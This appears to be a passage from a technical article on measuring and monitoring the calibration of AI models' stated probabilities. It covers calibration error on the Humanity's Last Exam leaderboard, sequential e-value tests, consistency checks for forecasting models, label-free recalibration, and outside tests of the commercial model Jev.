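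RMS error = √(Σ (share of answers in bin) × (average confidence − accuracy)²)

On the same bins this is never smaller than the ordinary expected calibration error, and it gives more weight to large gaps.

On 24 November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had an RMS calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20 points. The table gives that day's figures for some older models that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* had listed by May.

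| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the runner-up have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors differ by 31 points. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because with 100 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS error of only about 5 points by chance.

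When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Part of the improvement since then comes directly from higher accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 95% has a calibration error of 90 points if it is right 5% of the time and 40 points if it is right 55% of the time.

Wrong reference answers also inflate a model's measured error, because some of its correct answers are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a version that they update with corrections.

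How the questions were selected matters even more for interpreting these figures. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. Even if one of these models were perfectly calibrated on all the questions people wrote, it would look overconfident on the ones that passed this filter, and so would later models that make similar mistakes. The leaderboard therefore measures overconfidence on questions selected because earlier models got them wrong, and a model's calibration on ordinary questions may be much better.

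## Checking calibration after release

Standard calibration tests assume that a developer fixes the number of answers in advance and looks at the results once. After release, outcomes arrive every day, and she wants to know as soon as the model's probabilities go wrong. But testing every day raises the false alarm rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. If she applies a two-sided test at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals and always to all the answers so far, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. With a hundred tests the chance is about 37%, and if she never stops testing, the model will eventually fail.

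Waiting until the end of a planned test period can also hide miscalibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests it then, the p-value is invalid because she chose the sample size after seeing the data. If she waits the full year, an opposite bias in the second half may cancel the first, so that the model passes the test.

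### Betting against a stated confidence

An e-value is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone inspects it. Suppose a model gives each of its answers 90% confidence, and the developer suspects that only 80% are right. She starts with the number 1. After each labelled answer she multiplies it by the probability her suspicion gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the model gave:

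right answer: 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89

wrong answer: 0.2/0.1 = 2

She raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. The product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it on every answer, at odds that would be fair if the model's 90% were correct.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a familiar quantity:

ln(product) = (total log-loss of stating 90%) − (total log-loss of stating 80%)

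If 84 of the first 100 answers are right, the two totals are 45.7 and 44.5 nats. The difference is 1.2, so the product is about 3.3. A fixed test on exactly 100 answers would narrowly reject the model at this score. The running test would reject it at that point only if 81 or fewer answers were right, because the test has to stay valid no matter when the results are checked.

If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the KL divergence between 80% and 90%, or 0.044 nats per answer. The alarm comes when the logarithm reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes roughly 67 labelled answers. The exact average number of answers is between 67 and 83, because the alarm always comes on a wrong answer, which can raise the product from just under 20 to almost 40.

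The number of answers the test needs depends on the bet. If the true accuracy is 85%, a bet on 80% needs about 780 answers. If the true accuracy is above 85.5%, the product for that bet tends to shrink even though the model is still overconfident. A bet on 85% needs about 245 answers if the true accuracy is 85%, and about 85 answers if it is 80%. If the developer splits her dollar evenly between the two bets, the mixture bound guarantees that the log of her product is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below that of the better bet.

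Real models state many different confidences, so she chooses a corrected probability r for each stated probability v. She multiplies by r/v if the answer is right and by (1 − r)/(1 − v) if it is wrong. The correction can be a temperature that she refits to past outcomes, as long as she fixes it before seeing the next outcome. The logarithm of the product is the log-loss that her correction has saved so far. A saving of 0.01 nats per answer triggers the alarm after about 300 answers. The largest saving that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found with their two-parameter remapping was 0.001 nats, which would take about 3,000 answers.

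### Why false alarms stay rare

Suppose the model really is right 90% of the time, whatever has happened before. The expected value of the next factor is

0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2/0.1) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

Each step leaves the product unchanged on average, so its expected value is still 1 after any number of answers. This remains true if the developer stops betting the first time the product reaches 20.

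Let P be the chance that she has stopped by the nth answer. The product is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever she has stopped, so its expected value is at least 20P. Since the expected value is 1, P is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so the chance that a calibrated model ever triggers the alarm is at most 5%, even if she looks after every answer. This is Ville's inequality (1939). If the model is right more than 90% of the time, the expected factor is below 1 and the bound still holds.

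The proof assumes that each answer has at least a 90% chance of being right given all the earlier outcomes, but it doesn't require the answers to be independent. A model that is right 90% of the time overall but fails ten questions in a row about the same news event breaks this condition. Those ten failures alone multiply the product by 1,024. The developer should probably care about such clusters of errors, but if she doesn't, she would count the resulting alarm as false.

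### Weather and inflation forecasts

Arnold and colleagues apply the idea to numerical forecasts, betting that the percentiles at which the true values fall are not evenly spread. To place the bet, they fit a curve to past percentiles, and the factor is the height of that curve at the new percentile. In simulations with 360 forecasts, this method was better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow, but worse at detecting biased ones.

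They then tested about five years of corrected forecasts for 22 German weather stations. For day-ahead wind speeds at Schwerin, the percentiles over the whole period looked almost evenly spread, and the final product was close to zero. But the product had been above 10 million at the end of 2011, and the chance of it getting that high is at most one in 10 million if the forecasts are calibrated. The forecasts had been biased throughout, and the direction of the bias changed at about that time. On the island of Helgoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts grew only in the first half of each year, so the researchers concluded that the bias was seasonal.

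So the product can fall even when a model is miscalibrated, because the model may have started to err in a way that the current bet wasn't designed to detect.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used the same tests on monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One of their models summarises many economic series in a few common factors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test over the full period detected no miscalibration in its one-month forecasts for the euro area (p = 0.815). But the running product, which stayed near 1 for most of the period, began to climb in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the forecast ranges were too narrow for the inflation that followed the pandemic. Another family of models was badly overconfident about US inflation in the 2008–09 financial crisis. The running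 product detected this at every forecast horizon, but the full-period test missed it at the one-month horizon.

These are reconstructions, although each forecast used only data available at the time. The comparison also doesn't always favour e-values. For a simple no-change forecast of US inflation, the standard test found miscalibration at longer horizons where the running product showed little. At those horizons, the standard test treats overlapping forecasts as independent, which can make its evidence look stronger than it is.

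### When outcomes arrive late

Overlapping forecasts are a problem for e-values too. A forecaster who predicts inflation a year ahead every month has twelve forecasts pending at any time, and one oil shock can make all of them wrong. The factors for those forecasts then tend to be large together, and multiplying them counts the same shock twelve times.

Arnold and colleagues' correction splits the forecasts into h separate series, where h is the delay in steps. With a twelve-month delay, one series contains every January forecast, the next every February forecast, and so on. Within a series, each outcome is known by the next forecast, so Ville's inequality applies. The average of the h products is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance. To allow an alarm at any time, the forecaster averages the highest values the products have each reached so far and divides by e × ln h. For h = 12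 the divisor is 6.8, so this average has to reach about 135 instead of 20.

Thinning the data reduces the tests' power more than the higher threshold does. Grob and colleagues had 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area. Splitting these into twelve series leaves at most 15 forecasts in each, and Grob and colleagues report that the tests generally lose power at long horizons.

A chatbot's developer can often avoid the correction. If the model answers unrelated questions and knowing one outcome doesn't help her predict the others, a late label only delays when its factor enters the product, and the ordinary product remains valid.

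### Consistency checks without labels

Some forecasts can't be checked against outcomes because the outcomes come too late. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model several logically related questions and check whether its probabilities are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of two candidates, only one of whom can win. Someone could sell her a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents.

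Paleka and colleagues mainly measure inconsistency by the log-loss a forecaster would be certain to save by switching to the best consistent forecasts. If she gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the best replacements are about 45% and 55%, which save 0.01 nats in total whether or not the event occurs. They count a saving of 0.01 nats or more as a failure. The same ten-point inconsistency gives a larger saving when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

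"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applies ten checks to about a dozen forecasting set-ups built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and compares the results with Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. On questions from prediction markets, average inconsistency had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score, or 0.85 when inconsistency was measured by a second method based on hypothesis testing. On questions written from news articles, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.66. Error rates on part of MMLU were less correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

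The individual checks varied widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy. The best one tested whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and its correlation reached 0.92. The simplest one, which tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions. Some of this variation is surely chance, because there were so few forecasters. Part of the overall correlation also arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so the checks may not help distinguish two models of similar ability.

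Making a model's forecasts consistent does not make them accurate. Consistency checks can show that at least one probability is wrong, but not that the probabilities are right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that replaced its forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. This version did better on the checks used to adjust it, but did not reliably improve on other checks or on the Brier score.

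### Correcting a strong model with a weaker one

A model's forecasts can also conflict with those of another model known to be calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model estimates the chance that an investment will double. Its estimate is 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. A weaker model, known to be calibrated, always gives 50%. Investments must therefore double half the time, so the strong model is miscalibrated.

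The method moves the strong model's forecasts as little as possible until they agree with the weak one. Under squared error, this changes them to 20% and 80%. Let a and b be the true frequencies in the two halves. The average squared error falls by

½ × [(0.2a − 0.03) + (0.2b − 0.15)] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09

Because the weak model is calibrated, a + b must be 1, so the saving is exactly 0.01 whatever a and b are. Kong and colleagues prove a general version for other proper losses. An improvement is guaranteed if and only if no possible set of outcomes would make both models calibrated. The guaranteed saving is the distance between the strong model's forecasts and the nearest forecasts compatible with the weak model.

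The guarantee can fail if the weak model has errors. If investments actually double 40% of the time, a + b is 0.8, and the correction increases the squared error by 0.01. Kong and colleagues extend the theorem to a reference model with small errors, but improvement is then certain only if the gain from the correction exceeds the effect of those errors. Their method also requires enough unlabelled cases to estimate the joint distribution of the two models' forecasts, which is difficult for rare events.

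In the experiments, the reference for each instruction-tuned model was its own base model. The table shows expected calibration error on two sets of multiple-choice questions and includes results for temperature scaling, which needs labels.

| Model | Questions | Uncorrected | Corrected without labels | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
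| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Ministral-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The reference model's own calibration didn't predict how well the correction worked. The method helped least with Llama on MMLU-Redux, even though the base model's calibration error there was only 0.018. It worked very well with Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model's error was 0.139, and a developer without labels couldn't have told these two cases apart.

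### Obstacles for outsiders

Kong and colleagues' method requires a base model and the probabilities of the answer tokens. Customers of a commercial chatbot often get neither and have to rely on the confidence number in its written answer. Dixon (2026) warns in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that such a number doesn't establish reliability.

The probabilities a model states in words may not match its hidden token probabilities, so auditing one reveals little about the other. In *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, one about whether a label applied and one about whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.29 on average when the probabilities were read from the first token of the answer,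 and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words.

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. A running test may be slow to detect a resulting loss of calibration, because the gambler loses money while the model is calibrated. With the bet on 80%, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by about 0.037 nats per answer as long as the true accuracy is 90%, so after 1,000 answers it is near −37. If an update then lowers accuracy to 80%, the test needs about 900 more answers to raise the alarm, whereas a test started at the update would need about 67.

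Restarting the test every week solves this, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. It is better to spread the original dollar over many possible starting points. If the developer reserves a thousandth of it for a bet that starts at each of the first 1,000 answers, the total still has an expected value of 1, so Ville's inequality still holds. To raise an alarm, the bet that starts at the update has to grow by a factor of 20,000, which takes about 220 answers.

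Customers can watch for updates by repeating the same questions at intervals. They first need to know how much the probabilities vary without an update, since identical requests often return slightly different ones.

Labels are another difficulty, because the answers that get them are rarely a random sample. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users report 30% of its errors but confirm only 5% of its right answers. Of the labelled answers,

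(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 60%

are right, and an e-value test on them will soon accuse a calibrated model. Ville's inequality gives no protection, since the chance of a right answer *among labelled cases* really is only 60%. As with recalibration, checking a random sample of answers avoids this bias.

If outcomes take a year to be known and the provider releases a new version every few months, the evidence always concerns a model that is no longer in use. Because of such delays, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, which can be run before the outcomes are known. However, their results show that passing these checks would not prove that a forecaster is accurate.

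### Jev, a model sold as calibrated

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a model that takes a document and a set of questions with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. It does not write text. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder says that a new training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions produced these probabilities, and that all answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". The product is cheap and fast. Software can act on its output directly, for example by sending only the uncertain cases to a person, but this use depends on the probabilities being right.

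Rafe and Das (2026) say in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that TypeSafe published no calibration measurements. Islam (2026) adds in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that the launch post uses larger models' predictions as its reference probabilities. A model can agree with a larger model and still be poorly calibrated, since the larger model may be overconfident too.

Outsiders soon ran their own tests. Islam had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Li and colleagues gave it 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about each label separately. Islam also cites a test in which Jev had to predict rolls of a fair die.

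| Test | Average stated probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Banking messages, all answers | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Banking messages, answers at 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Banking messages, answers at 60–70% | about 65% | 44% |
| Single labels, one of three correct | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| Chosen face of a fair die | 82.9% | 19.0% |

The check in the single-label row needs no labelled data. One label in three is correct whatever the answers are, so calibrated probabilities must average one third. Jev was still more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, although that was about five times what its random variation between repeated requests would produce.

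A customer needs few labelled messages to detect an error of the size Islam found. If every answer had stated the average confidence of 88.1%, a bet on an accuracy of 79.5% would have grown to 20 times its starting stake after about 100 labelled messages.

Rafe and Das tested Jev on police reports of traffic accidents in Texas, using 2,416 human judgments of the reports' contents. They did not rely on the boxes that officers tick on the same forms, because officers often leave out a factor that they mention in the text. A model that correctly finds the factor there would then look wrong. Jev ranked cases well against the human judgments but overestimated how common the factors were. Recalibrating it on these judgments cut its calibration error on held-out cases from 0.023 to 0.007. Only one of two leading language models tested on the same reports was calibrated as delivered.

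Part of the error comes from rounding. Jev gives its probabilities to two decimals, and Li and colleagues note that it never gave exactly 0 in the 2.4 million answers that Rafe and Das collected. If the smallest probability it gives is 1%, it overstates the probability of something that appears in one report in a thousand by at least a factor of ten.

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no product of this kind can be calibrated for every customer. Two companies that send Jev the same message with the same instructions get the same probability, even if such messages are spam more often at one company than at the other. This is the problem of changing base rates again, and the objection is sound whenever customers differ in ways that the input doesn't show. A customer could add the missing information to the input, but Jev doesn't always use what the input contains. Molas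 cites an example in which Jev gave heads a 92% chance although the prompt described a fair coin.

The outside tests support Molas in another way. Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough on the Texas reports and too extreme on the banking messages, so TypeSafe could not solve the problem with one remapping for everybody.

Molas advises customers to treat the probabilities as scores that rank cases, and to fit a remapping to a few hundred labelled examples of their own. Islam found that fewer were enough, since a single temperature fitted to 50 messages reduced the typical calibration error on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and fitting it to 400 reduced the error only to 0.058. However, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the banking messages, and no temperature can correct that.
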